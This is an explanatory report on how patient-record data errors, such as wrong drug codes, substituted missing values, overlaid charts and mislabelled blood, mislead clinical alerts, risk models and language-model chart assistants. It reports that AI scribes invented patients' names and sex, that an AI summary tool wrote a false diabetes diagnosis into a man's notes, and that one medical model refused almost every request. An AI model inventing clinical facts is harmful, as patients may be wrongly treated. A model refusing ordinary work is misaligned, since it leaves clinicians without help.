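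In the meantime, doctors at the 166 hospitals on the old system were supposed to check for drug interactions by hand. A VA leader said many veterans take 10 to 20 drugs or more, so adding one drug can mean looking up 20 combinations. The VA said every hospital had acknowledged its June 2023 safety notice, but this doesn't show that doctors did the checks.

Letting wrong entries expire solves the problem for a safety check that reads only current prescriptions, but it may not solve it for a prediction model trained on past ones. If the inactive entries keep their wrong numbers, a developer who extracts five years of drug histories from the repository will get those numbers too, and an ordinary drug name won't show that they are wrong.

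The inspectors describe one patient whose care was affected by the faulty data, a veteran with a brain injury who entered a residential treatment programme at an old-system site in spring 2023. The injury had left the patient unable to make enough cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with stress, so the patient took daily prednisone to replace it. A pharmacist compiled the drug list before admission, but the latest prednisone prescription, about a month old, had not reached the old system. The previous one appeared to have finished at least three months earlier.

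On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner went through the medication list with the patient, who could not say what some of the drugs were for. The patient's spouse, who helped manage the medicines, had not taken part in the pharmacist's review. The software also showed a false interaction warning, which the nurse practitioner dismissed, and nobody ordered prednisone. By the fifth day the patient was angry and withdrawn, felt faint and could not focus, but managed to tell a nurse about needing prednisone for life and showed the nurse the prescription on a phone. Staff called an ambulance, and the patient received prednisone in an emergency room and returned that evening. The patient could have died from a lack of cortisol.

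This case involved both of the VA's faults. The drug list left out a prescription the patient needed, and the false warning resembled the one that had exposed the wrong drug numbers. A separate read-only viewer would have shown the prescription, but staff had to open it, whereas the drug list was already in front of them.

The VA didn't know how many others had suffered harm, and it could not separate the patients affected by the faulty data feed from the rest. As late as December 2023, a VA leader knew of no comprehensive plan to look for harm. A draft letter to patients had no release date, and nobody was responsible for sending it. A different error at the VA's Columbus site was easier to review because staff could list the nearly 550 patients involved and check what had happened to them. Nurses there had cancelled more than 1,000 drug orders by pressing a button labelled "complete", which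 they thought would finish the review of a patient's medicines.

The VA Office of Inspector General has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented. It closed the one on notifying patients in November 2024, the one on correcting the data in February 2025 and the one on reviewing patients for harm in May 2025. Its public record of the closures does not include the number of patients harmed.

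The VA has resumed its move to the new system. Eleven hospitals had switched during 2026 by late August, and two more were due to follow by the end of the year (Hughes, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana*). The VA plans to move the last hospitals by 2031, so the two systems will have to exchange data for several more years.

The programme's safety record is still in dispute. Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026) reported in January that 32 of the inspectors' recommendations remained open. Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears* reports staff complaints of wrong doses, missed alerts and living patients marked as dead. A prediction model trained on records with that last error would learn from false deaths. *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health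 record system* (Graham, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 the association had asked Congress for a pause and independent safety reviews. These complaints concern the new system in general, and none shows that the wrong drug numbers have returned.

### QCovid: guesses in place of missing data

QCovid is a statistical model from the University of Oxford that estimates a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and becoming seriously ill or dying. In February 2021, the English health service ran it on central records to find people to add to the Shielded Patient List, whose members were advised to stay at home and had priority for vaccination. The records came from seven national datasets, some of which lacked information the model needed.

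NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* lists the values used in place of missing data. For a missing weight or height, the model received a body mass index (BMI) of 31, which counts as obese. For a missing ethnicity or sex, it received whichever value carried the highest risk. Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reported that the highest-risk value for ethnicity was Black. A missing postcode was treated as average deprivation.

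NHS Digital describes 31 as the midpoint of the BMI data it had. The number is also halfway between 15 and 47, the lowest and highest values the assessment accepted, which may explain why it is well above the BMI of a typical adult.

The substituted values usually raised risk estimates. One threshold for joining the list was a risk ten times that of a person of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. Suppose a woman's illnesses multiply her risk by six, and her record lacks both weight and ethnicity. If the two substituted values together double that estimate, her estimated risk is twelve times the baseline, which puts her on the list. NHS Digital told Pulse that a single substituted value was "highly unlikely" to take anyone over the threshold.

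The exercise added 1.7 million people to the list. About 430,000 people had at least one substituted value, so they made up at most about a quarter of the additions. The share was probably smaller, because NHS Digital also told GPs about substituted values in patients who had stayed below the threshold. Not all of these scores were too high. A person with an unrecorded BMI of 40 received a score that was too low, and the substituted value was correct for a Black patient with no recorded ethnicity.

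This fault was known from the start because it was a deliberate choice. NHS Digital did not want to underestimate anyone's risk and so leave vulnerable people off the list, and officials at the Department of Health and Social Care chose the cautious approach on clinical advice. The patient's GP record showed whether the assessment had used a substituted value. Pulse brought the scale of the practice to wider attention in March 2021.

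A coding problem also made some women who had once had diabetes during pregnancy, which often goes away after the birth, appear in the data as having ordinary diabetes. If that was their only significant condition and their recent blood sugar and BMI were within set limits, they could ask to come off the list. Officials left the substituted values in place and relied on GPs to remove people who did not belong on the list. It closed in June 2022.

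The documented harms are anxiety and extra work for GPs. One GP told Pulse that a repeat review of her patients had taken many hours and still left cases unresolved. People added to the shielding list unnecessarily may also have stayed at home for weeks, although shielding was voluntary. Being on the list also got some of them vaccinated sooner, and because doses were scarce, others presumably waited longer.

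Officials had good reason to accept these drawbacks in February 2021, when missing a vulnerable person could be fatal and adding someone by mistake was usually reversible. Assuming low risk when data were missing would have harmed people with incomplete records. In QRISK2, for example, a diagnosis missing from the translation table counted as no disease, and the doctor could not see this. QCovid's assumptions were cautious and visible to the GP, who could question the score. The same approach would not suit every model. A hospital model that treated every missing blood test as abnormal would raise so many alarms that doctors would stop paying attention.

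### Alerts that stop when a code changes

Hospital record systems also contain hundreds of simpler rules that remind doctors to order a test or consider a drug. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four failures of such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can damage the thyroid. One software rule suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The rule still worked for patients who had started the drug earlier, because their records kept the old code, but it failed for everyone who started afterwards.

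The failure was invisible at first because no new patient would have triggered the alert until a year had passed. The number of alerts then declined slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug. In February 2013, a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert to colleagues, and it did not appear. The team corrected the rule the next day.

Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the daily numbers from the periods when the rule had worked, allowing for weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but there were only 23,519, so about 29% were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller than the 9,774 missing alerts, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The researchers did not count how many patients developed thyroid disease that a test would have caught earlier.

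They then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that others had failed too:

| Alert | Fault | Effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Graphs, after someone had already corrected the rule |
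| Reminders of many kinds | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users reported it at once |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | An outside drug database returned empty lists after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users reported it almost at once |

The amiodarone and aspirin failures were data-feed faults, but the other two came from a mistaken edit and a programming change. The two faults that removed alerts went unnoticed for years, while the two that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks. During the upgrade fault, for example, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy.

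Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts from 14 American healthcare organisations. New codes that nobody had added to the rules were the third most common cause, after mistakes in building rules and in designing them. One hospital had a reminder to measure blood levels of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. When a new brand arrived, staff added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the reminder, which could then miss patients taking that brand. A laboratory can cause the opposite error by changing a test's code, because the software may then keep asking for a test that the patient has already had.

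Most of the 68 cases came to light because users complained, so the collection probably underrepresents missing alerts. It also has too little information to classify the cases by their effect on patients.

A drug's code can also be correct and still produce an error if a rule ignores how the patient takes the drug. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures of this kind. At several hospitals, an alert suggesting beta-blockers for heart patients did not appear for those using timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol is a beta-blocker, even though the drops don't replace heart treatment. A COVID-19 vaccination tool counted steroid injections into a joint as a sign of a weakened immune system.

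Another hospital's software stopped suggesting quitting support for smokers who used a new nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray contains varenicline, which smokers take as a tablet to help them quit. One of the researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check his hospital's drug lists.

The frequency of these failures is uncertain. In the Boston team's survey of hospital information chiefs, 27 of 29 had seen at least one, and 18 had seen failures linked to changed codes or data fields. But the team recruited volunteers through a professional mailing list, and people who had seen a failure may have been more likely to reply. Nearly a decade later, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues were still working on how to find faulty alerts in a large healthcare system (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025).

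There is less evidence that faulty data feeds have injured patients. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision-support software, attributes some patient harm to the use of these systems, but part of that harm came from confusing screens rather than faulty data or rules.

The same fault would be harder to catch in a prediction model than in the amiodarone rule. When a rule stops recognising a drug, its alerts disappear, and someone counting them can notice. A model that uses hundreds of inputs still produces a score for every patient when one input goes missing, and most scores change only slightly, as happened with QRISK2.

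### Why false matches seldom appear in incident reports

None of these cases involved a false match, but that is weak evidence that false matches are rare or harmless, because they are much harder to notice than integration faults.

Integration faults are easier to trace than false matches because they repeat the same error across many patients. Every patient at the Boston hospital who started amiodarone after November 2009 had the same unrecognised code, so one failed demonstration revealed the cause. A false match affects only one or two people, and different data end up in the wrong chart each time. In the English children's registry, 0.2% of the records that should have stayed separate were wrongly joined. Errors at about that rate would change the total number of alerts by a fraction of a percent, and nobody at the Boston hospital had noticed even a 29% shortfall.

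The way hospitals classify incidents also hides false matches. Wright and colleagues count a malfunction when an alert "does not work as designed or expected". If a clerk files another man's creatinine result in John Smith's chart and a kidney alert appears, the alert has worked as designed. Staff would probably report a registration error and not mention the alert. The VA's safety team sorted reports of problems at the first hospital on the new system into nine categories, with "identity" and "pharmacy" separate. A report about a mixed-up chart could go under identity even if a wrong drug warning harmed the patient.

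Mixed-up charts are also less likely to be publicised. TPP and Oracle Health each had to correct one piece of software and consider thousands of patients, so regulators or inspectors got involved and published their findings. A mixed-up chart involves one hospital, whose records staff separate the two patients' data, and no other hospital needs a warning.

That correction can also destroy the evidence. Once the creatinine result is back in the right chart, the model recalculates John Smith's risk and the wrong score may disappear. A language model's summary may be lost in the same way if nobody saved it. Unless the hospital has kept the old output and the data behind it, nobody can show afterwards that a false match changed what a doctor did.

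## What do language models do with a record that is wrong or incomplete?

If another man's creatinine result is in John Smith's chart, a prediction model produces a wrong number, while a language model writes a wrong account of his illness. It might write that his kidney function has fallen sharply since last year and that his painkiller may be the reason. Both statements follow from the chart, but the account is wrong for both men because it mixes their records.

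### From a question to an answer

A chart assistant usually answers a doctor's question in four steps. It gets the patient identifier, normally from the chart that the doctor has open. It gathers the documents and results under that identifier. It searches them for passages relevant to the question, because a long chart may not fit into the model's context window (the amount of text the model can read at once). Then the model writes an answer from those passages. The patient index therefore determines whose data the model will see before the model reads anything.

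Stanford Medicine opened ChatEHR, one of the best-documented assistants, to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers in September 2025. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user opens a tab inside the record system and chooses which kinds of data to load and from what dates. The software assembles the selected data for one patient, mostly in FHIR (the standard format for exchanging health records), and passes all of it to the model. A full history can run to 20 million tokens, or word fragments. If the selection is too long for the model, the software splits it, sends the pieces in parallel and combines the responses.

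ChatEHR therefore replaces the search step with the user's menu choices. The model doesn't receive records of a hospital stay from before the chosen start date, just as it wouldn't receive records that a search failed to find. If the notes don't contain the answer, the model's standing instructions are to explain that the information is missing or may fall outside the selected period.

More than half of the sessions also load records from other institutions, which can be valuable. In one pilot case, almost 70 stains had failed to identify a lymph node biopsy. ChatEHR found a cancer diagnosis from an outside institution, and specialists then settled the case. But outside records are linked to patients by the same kind of matching that, in AHIMA's example, put one cousin's penicillin allergy into the other's history.

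Some assistants are agents that send their own requests to the record system, and they can introduce identifier errors themselves. Staff know a patient by a hospital record number, but the FHIR server uses an internal identifier, which the agent has to look up before it requests anything else. *GRASP* (2026), which describes a way for agents to improve by writing reusable instructions, includes an instruction for this step. The instruction lists errors such as requesting blood test results before the lookup has returned, or using only the digits of the record number as the internal identifier. The server would usually return an empty list for such a request, as it would for a patient who has never had the test.

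### Four failures and what the text gives away

Even when the agent looks up the identifier correctly, the assistant can still end up with the wrong text, or without text it needed.

| Failure | What the model receives | Can the model notice it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay: the identifier leads to a chart that holds two people's data | Both people's data under one name | Sometimes, if the histories clash, but not from a single plausible test result |
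| Hidden duplicate: some documents sit under a second identifier | A shorter history that reads as complete | Almost never, unless a letter mentions a visit that isn't there |
| Misfiled note: a document about someone else is in the right chart | One document that doesn't fit | Often, if the document gives another name, age or sex |
| Missing patient filter: the search covers everybody's documents | Passages from several people | Only if the passages name their patients or contradict each other |

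If another man's creatinine result is filed in John Smith's record, the model receives a value, a unit and a date under John Smith's identifier, with no sign that the result belongs to someone else. Misfiled notes may contradict the patient's own. If one note says a surgeon removed the patient's gallbladder in 2019 and a 2024 scan shows it in place, a careful reader would wonder whether the notes describe one person. ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the model several times that the notes belong to a single patient, which makes it more likely to attribute the contradiction to something else, such as a mistake in the scan report.

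Language models have trouble with contradictory sources in general. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions about medicines. The models answered from research abstracts, and their answers were compared with official Australian leaflets. Answers were less accurate when very similar abstracts contradicted each other. Charts are harder still, because many contradictions in them aren't errors. For example, a patient can be on a drug in March and off it in May.

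A misfiled note is technically an overlay of one document, but it is easier to spot because it often still carries the other person's details. Both doctors and patients report these errors. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, collected 65 reports of staff selecting or managing the wrong patient's record, including one of a surgical consent form uploaded to the wrong file. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), an American survey, found that one in five patients who had read their notes reported a mistake. Notes about the wrong patient were among the most common mistakes that patients rated as very serious.

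*A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) quotes a hospital incident report in which a nurse found another patient's electronic record attached to the file of a woman admitted the day before. The nurse saw that the drugs on the woman's chart were not the ones she usually took, but staff had already given them to her. The nurse noticed because there was a list of the woman's usual medications to compare against. A model could make the same comparison if it were given both lists.

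Some information about other people belongs in a patient's chart, such as a father's heart attack or a sister's breast cancer, and the model has to keep it apart from the patient's own history. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written notes, gives its checker the example of a note that attributes an uncle's illness to the father.

Similarity search turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages closest to the question. A search about kidney problems returns the passages that discuss kidneys most directly, whichever patient they describe. Developers therefore store a patient identifier with every passage and restrict the search to the relevant patient. Leaving out this filter is a programming fault. *Medi-Gemma* (2026), a design for a clinical assistant, uses a filter that accepts only an exact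 match on the identifier.

Without the filter, the model may have little chance of detecting that a passage is about a different patient, because software usually cuts documents into short passages before indexing them. If it cuts a letter of 5,000 characters into pieces of 500 that overlap by 50, only one of the 11 pieces contains the heading with the patient's name. Any of the other ten might begin "She was started on" without identifying her. ChatEHR is less exposed to this problem because it assembles one patient's data before passing any of it to the model.

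An exact filter does not prevent the other three failures. It follows the patient index even where the index is wrong, so it lets an overlaid result through and excludes a document filed under a duplicate identifier.

### Does the model report that evidence is missing?

When a patient has a hidden duplicate record, the best answer a model can give is that this chart has no record of what was asked. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give this answer. The team, from the record-system company Oracle Health, edited computer-generated charts for 225 imaginary patients so that the right answer to a question could be any of four. A typical question is whether the patient received a vaccine at the latest completed visit. The answer is yes if the chart records the vaccination, no if it records that the vaccination was not done, "conflicting evidence"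 if it contains both entries, and "insufficient evidence" if it contains neither.

In the 900 tasks where the evidence was insufficient, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right label 49% of the time, partly by luck. FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", and in 239 of those tasks the model never retrieved the visit. A model that finds nothing can correctly answer "insufficient evidence" without having looked at the relevant records. When the researchers told Luna to search for "finished", it found the visit every time, and its overall score across all four kinds of task rose from 41% to 51%. But its accuracy on the insufficient-evidence tasks fell to 29%, because it was more likely to take something in the records for an answer once it had them to read.

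On edited charts from 74 real, de-identified patients, Luna and a sister model, Terra, recognised insufficient evidence in 1 of 296 attempts. When given complete rules on which entries count as evidence, they recognised it in all 296. A doctor typing a question won't supply such rules, but a hospital could put them in the assistant's standing instructions.

Giving models incomplete rules can do harm. One short note told the models which test results were usable but not how to treat conflicting ones. With this note, Terra reported a positive finding as settled in 18 of 32 cases with conflicting results, compared with 7 of 32 when it had an irrelevant note of the same length. An overlay can create this kind of conflict by putting one patient's normal result next to another's abnormal one.

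The benchmark uses its own rules, and the tests mainly show that models can follow rules they are given. Still, two clinicians who independently reviewed 24 cases agreed with the benchmark on all nine that lacked evidence and all nine with conflicting evidence.

*EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for chart summaries, recommends stating that allergy data was unavailable if the request for it failed, because leaving allergies out suggests that the patient has none. If the allergy is in a hidden duplicate record, however, the request succeeds and returns an empty list, so the software has no failure to report. A doctor who then reads "no recorded allergies" as "no allergies" makes the same mistake as an analyst who counts every unlinked patient as a survivor.

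### Checking an answer against the wrong chart

Hospitals that test chart assistants usually check the output against the chart. Shah and colleagues examined 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote between September and December 2025. They split each summary into short pieces, found up to 200 similar passages in the patient's record for each piece, and had a second model judge whether those passages supported the piece. The summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that the record contradicts). Half of the summaries had at most one such error.

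These figures measure whether a summary matches the chart, not whether it is true of the patient. If a summary states that John Smith's creatinine has reached 180, the checker finds the overlaid result and marks the statement as supported. If a summary states that his kidney function is normal, which is true, the checker may mark it as inaccurate. The method checks only what the summary contains, so it doesn't count missing facts. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, models used as checkers are generally weak at detecting omissions.

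Shah and colleagues plan to add automatic citations that link each fact to its exact place in the record. These links will expose invented statements, but not errors in the record itself. If another patient's creatinine result has been entered in the chart, the link will lead to a real laboratory result in the open chart, which is likely to reassure the doctor.

### False statements in realistic notes

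In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* on how readily language models accept false medical statements. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, describes three test sets. The first contained real hospital discharge notes, each with a single fabricated recommendation inserted by two physicians. The second contained 140 health myths from public forums, and the third contained simulated cases that physicians had validated. The researchers asked each model to identify incorrect or fabricated information, first in neutral wording and then with one of ten kinds of faulty argument attached.

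The summary reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models, but Mount Sinai's own announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with neutral wording, the models accepted 46.1% of the fabrications in discharge notes and 8.9% of the forum myths. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) rounds the discharge-note figure up to 47%. The fabrications included advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus and to avoid citrus fruit before laboratory tests.

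The researchers conclude that models take confident clinical language as true by default. They may be right, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the notes and forum posts contained different claims. Some forum myths, such as putting garlic in the rectum, are absurd in any wording, while the advice about citrus sounds like something a cautious nurse might say. The simulated cases were also clinical, yet models seldom accepted their false content. A cleaner test would put the same claim in a discharge note and a forum post.

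The ten faulty arguments are better evidence that apparent authority matters. Most of them made the models more suspicious, but the models accepted a statement more often when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. Text from another patient's chart has this kind of authority, since a real clinician usually wrote it.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o, the most robust of them, accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, and several small models accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged above 45%, while those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Today's best models would probably do much better, but hospitals may not always use them. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) notes that language models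 appeal for clinical use partly because they can run locally, which avoids sending patient data to an outside company. A hospital's own computers may only have room for a small model.

A low acceptance rate doesn't always show good judgement. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted nothing because it refused to answer almost every request, and a model that called every note faulty would also score perfectly. *Toward Better Assessment* guards against this by giving models pairs of notes that differ in one sentence, so a model with a default answer labels both notes the same.

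As a guide to how models handle linkage errors, the 46% is too harsh because the models tested are old, and too generous because medical knowledge can expose a false recommendation and the prompt asked the models to look for one. Medical knowledge can't reveal that an ordinary diagnosis of diabetes belongs to a different John Smith, and a doctor who asks for a summary isn't asking the model to look for errors. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an earlier experiment by the same group that has the same limit. Models elaborated on made-up diseases and tests, and a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced this. The warning helps because the made-up diseases and tests don't exist, whereas a misplaced diagnosis is a real disease. None of these experiments inserted a true statement about a different patient.

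### Will missed records matter more than invented facts?

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* that missing information will become a bigger problem for medical language models than hallucinations, which have been the focus of most discussion of these models' errors.

Omissions are harder to catch than unsupported statements. A doctor can follow a source link and see that a statement has no basis, but no link leads to a fact the answer left out. The only complete check is to read the whole chart, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Omissions are hard to measure for the same reason. Calculating what share of the relevant documents a search found requires knowing all of them, and nobody can label every relevant document in a large collection.

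They also expect the two problems to improve at different speeds. Language models have advanced quickly, but most search engines still rely mainly on matching words or comparing numerical representations of text. Meanwhile, charts keep growing as hospitals exchange more data. In an ongoing interview study, all eight clinicians so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had given serious thought to omissions until the interviewer brought them up.

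Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no large study measuring how much omissions affect care, and that models that can read longer texts will need to leave less out. ChatEHR already passes everything the user selects to the model, so there is no search step that could miss a letter. The model may still fail to mention a fact it was given, or lose a connection between two facts when the software splits a long chart.

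In a 2020 competition to search COVID-19 research, a system based on 1960s methods won the first round. By the third round, when developers had data to tune their systems, modern methods were clearly better. This suggests that search can improve quickly where people have examples to learn from, though hospitals seldom have such examples for their own charts.

Hallucinations also remain a problem. The average Stanford summary contained 2.33 unsupported claims, while the number of omissions is unknown. Source links help only if doctors use them, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that few do. It is therefore unproven which problem is worse, but they are right that omissions are harder to detect.

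Suppose a missed match leaves a fifth of a patient's relevant documents under a duplicate identifier, and a search finds 95% of the relevant documents in the open chart. The search has then found 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the patient's relevant documents, but a test that uses the open chart as its reference will give a figure of 95%. A better search engine, or a model that can read the whole chart, could raise the 76% to at most 80%, because the remaining documents are not in that chart.

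### When the answer goes back into the chart

An error in an assistant's answer may disappear when the doctor closes the window, but it lasts if someone saves the text to the chart. Suppose an assistant drafts John Smith's discharge summary while another man's creatinine result is in his record. The draft lists kidney disease, the doctor signs it, and a clerk adds the diagnosis code to his problem list. At his next visit, a search about his kidneys finds the blood result, the summary and the code. The summary and the code both derive from the blood result, but the three appear to be separate pieces of evidence. If records staff then move the creatinine result to the right chart, the summary and the code remain, and nothing in John Smith's chart contradicts them. Correcting the record would require knowing the provenance of these texts, including whether they drew on the result.

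Language models that store notes about their users between conversations have a similar problem. In *MEMGUARD*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed the errors of such systems on a set of long conversations. They traced 97.7% of the cases where a model answered without enough evidence in the conversation to an earlier step, when the system stored something unsupported or too general. In one illustration, the system stores a friend's good experience with ibuprofen as a general fact that the drug works and leaves out the warning about asthma. The study used ordinary conversations rather than medical records, but the mechanism should also apply to charts, because a later reader sees the stored sentence without the doubts that surrounded it.

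AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, write into charts every day. *One note in three* (2026) checked the notes of three commercial scribes and found about 49 distinct errors, spread over 34 consultations, in which a scribe had invented details of a patient's identity. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribe made one up. One scribe described a man who had given his name as "a 32-year-old woman", and called another patient Gemzar, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. The scribes in this test had no access to patient records. A scribe connected to the chart can take the name and sex from there, but it will use whichever chart is open, and doctors in the Swiss survey described entering orders while the previous patient's record was still on the screen.

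Invented identity details also weaken the best clue that a note is misfiled. If a scribe sometimes wrongly guesses that a male patient is a woman, a note in his chart that describes a woman no longer shows that it belongs to someone else.

In a London case, an AI summary saved in a healthy man's notes led to an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. Nolan (2025) describes the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The man, who was in his mid-twenties, had a routine blood test the day after he received the invitation. A nurse there questioned the diagnosis and looked through his notes with him. The diagnosis came from a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming letters. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time of the summary. The summary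 left out the tonsillitis and described chest pain, breathlessness, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

There is no sign that the details belonged to another real patient. The address reads like placeholder text from a sample letter, but the cause is not public, and Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. The invitation presumably resulted from the false diagnosis in the patient's record.

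The NHS attributed the incident to human error. Its representative, Dr Matthew Noble, said the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and a person must review every document before filing it. In this case, a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and begun correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries.

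The two accounts are compatible. The software wrote the false summary, and the reviewer put it into the record by mistake. The review partly worked, in that the reviewer saw the summary was wrong, presumably because it didn't match the hospital's letter. If the hospital had sent a letter about a different patient under this man's name, an accurate summary would have matched the letter, and the reviewer would have had no mismatch to notice.

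## Can data from the wrong patient be recognised when it arrives?

To notice that a blood result in a patient's record belongs to someone else, a laboratory must compare it with something, usually the patient's previous result. Most research on this comparison concerns "wrong blood in tube", in which a blood sample is labelled with another patient's identity.

### How often does it happen?

Staff can draw blood from the wrong patient and label it as the intended patient's, or draw from the right patient and use someone else's label. In 2025, UK hospitals reported 992 such near misses, all caught before anyone came to harm, to SHOT, the national scheme that monitors transfusion safety. This was more than in any earlier year. In 394 of them, staff had failed to identify the patient correctly when drawing the blood, and in 335 someone had labelled the tube away from the patient (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs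 and Molloy, 2026, *Near Miss*). Hospitals gave both patients' blood groups in 719 cases, and in 336 of those the patient could have received incompatible blood.

Nobody knows how often blood samples are labelled with the wrong patient's details, because the estimates depend on how hard people look. Hospitals taking part in a UK audit reported 92 cases in October 2022, or about 1 in 5,800 of the roughly 536,000 transfusion samples that the audit's other figures imply for that month (NHS Blood and Transplant's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2023)). In *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified*, Raymond, Dell'Osso and colleagues (2024) searched for errors that nobody had noticed. They determined the blood type of two or more blood count samples with the same patient's label and found 3.17 discrepancies per 1,000. Over the same period, the laboratory had recognised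 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000. If both figures are right, staff were catching about a quarter of the errors.

Even 3.17 may be too low, because a mix-up between two people with the same blood type leaves no discrepancy. Two random people in Britain share an ABO group (A, B, AB or O) nearly 40% of the time, but the groups matched in only 140 of the 719 cases in the SHOT reports, or 19%. Mix-ups between people of the same group probably happen about as often as chance would suggest but go unnoticed more often.

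### Delta checks

A delta check flags a laboratory result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one. In *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021) set limits for 19 measures at a Barcelona hospital. The limits were the 5th and 95th percentiles of the percentage change between consecutive results from the same inpatient, so a tenth of ordinary changes fall outside them.

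For creatinine, the limits on change were −25% and +40%. If John Smith's last value was 80 and another man's result of 180 arrives under his name, the change is +125% and the check flags it. If the other man's result is 100, the change is +25% and the check does not flag it.

The researchers then applied their limits to 12 samples that staff had found to be mislabelled:

| Measure | Limits | Mislabelled samples flagged |
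|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | −25% to +40% | 10 of 12 |
| Albumin (a blood protein) | −17% to +21% | 5 of 5 |
| Potassium | −19% to +22% | 6 of 12 |
| Haemoglobin | −18% to +20% | 6 of 12 |
| Average red cell volume | −4% to +4% | 4 of 12 |
| Glucose | −37% to +68% | 3 of 12 |

Together, the limits caught all 12, but with many false alarms. If five measures each flagged a tenth of ordinary results independently, 41% of ordinary samples would be flagged by at least one of them. The measures are partly correlated, so the real share is lower, but there would still be many samples to investigate. The test also gives little evidence of whether the limits would catch errors that go unnoticed, because staff had already found these 12 through the laboratory's usual procedure.

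*Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) describes a comparison in which only 0.37% of delta-check alarms were real errors. A machine learning model tested on the same data raised that share to 44%, but it needed at least three earlier samples from each patient.

### Training on artificial mix-ups

Laboratory staff are doing well if they find a handful of wrong-blood errors in a year, according to Chris Farrell, a chemical pathologist at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney. That is far too few to train a model. Farrell describes the usual solution in the Clinical Chemistry podcast *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood* (2023). Researchers collect a current and a previous result from each of thousands of patients, then replace the current result with another patient's in half of the pairs. The model learns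 to tell the swapped pairs from the genuine ones.

Such a model can combine several small changes, none of which would exceed a delta limit alone. It works best with measures that stay steady in one person but differ between people. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) looked for the most useful blood count measures, using 799,721 samples from 154,998 patients at a German hospital. They swapped results only between patients on the same ward within the same 24 hours, since real mix-ups are likely to happen under those conditions.

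Average red blood cell volume alone classified 83% of pairs correctly. Adding variation in cell size raised this to 89%, and all nine measures together reached 94%, with hardly any gain beyond six. These figures may be slightly too high because some patients appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers also assumed that the hospital's file contained no real mix-ups.

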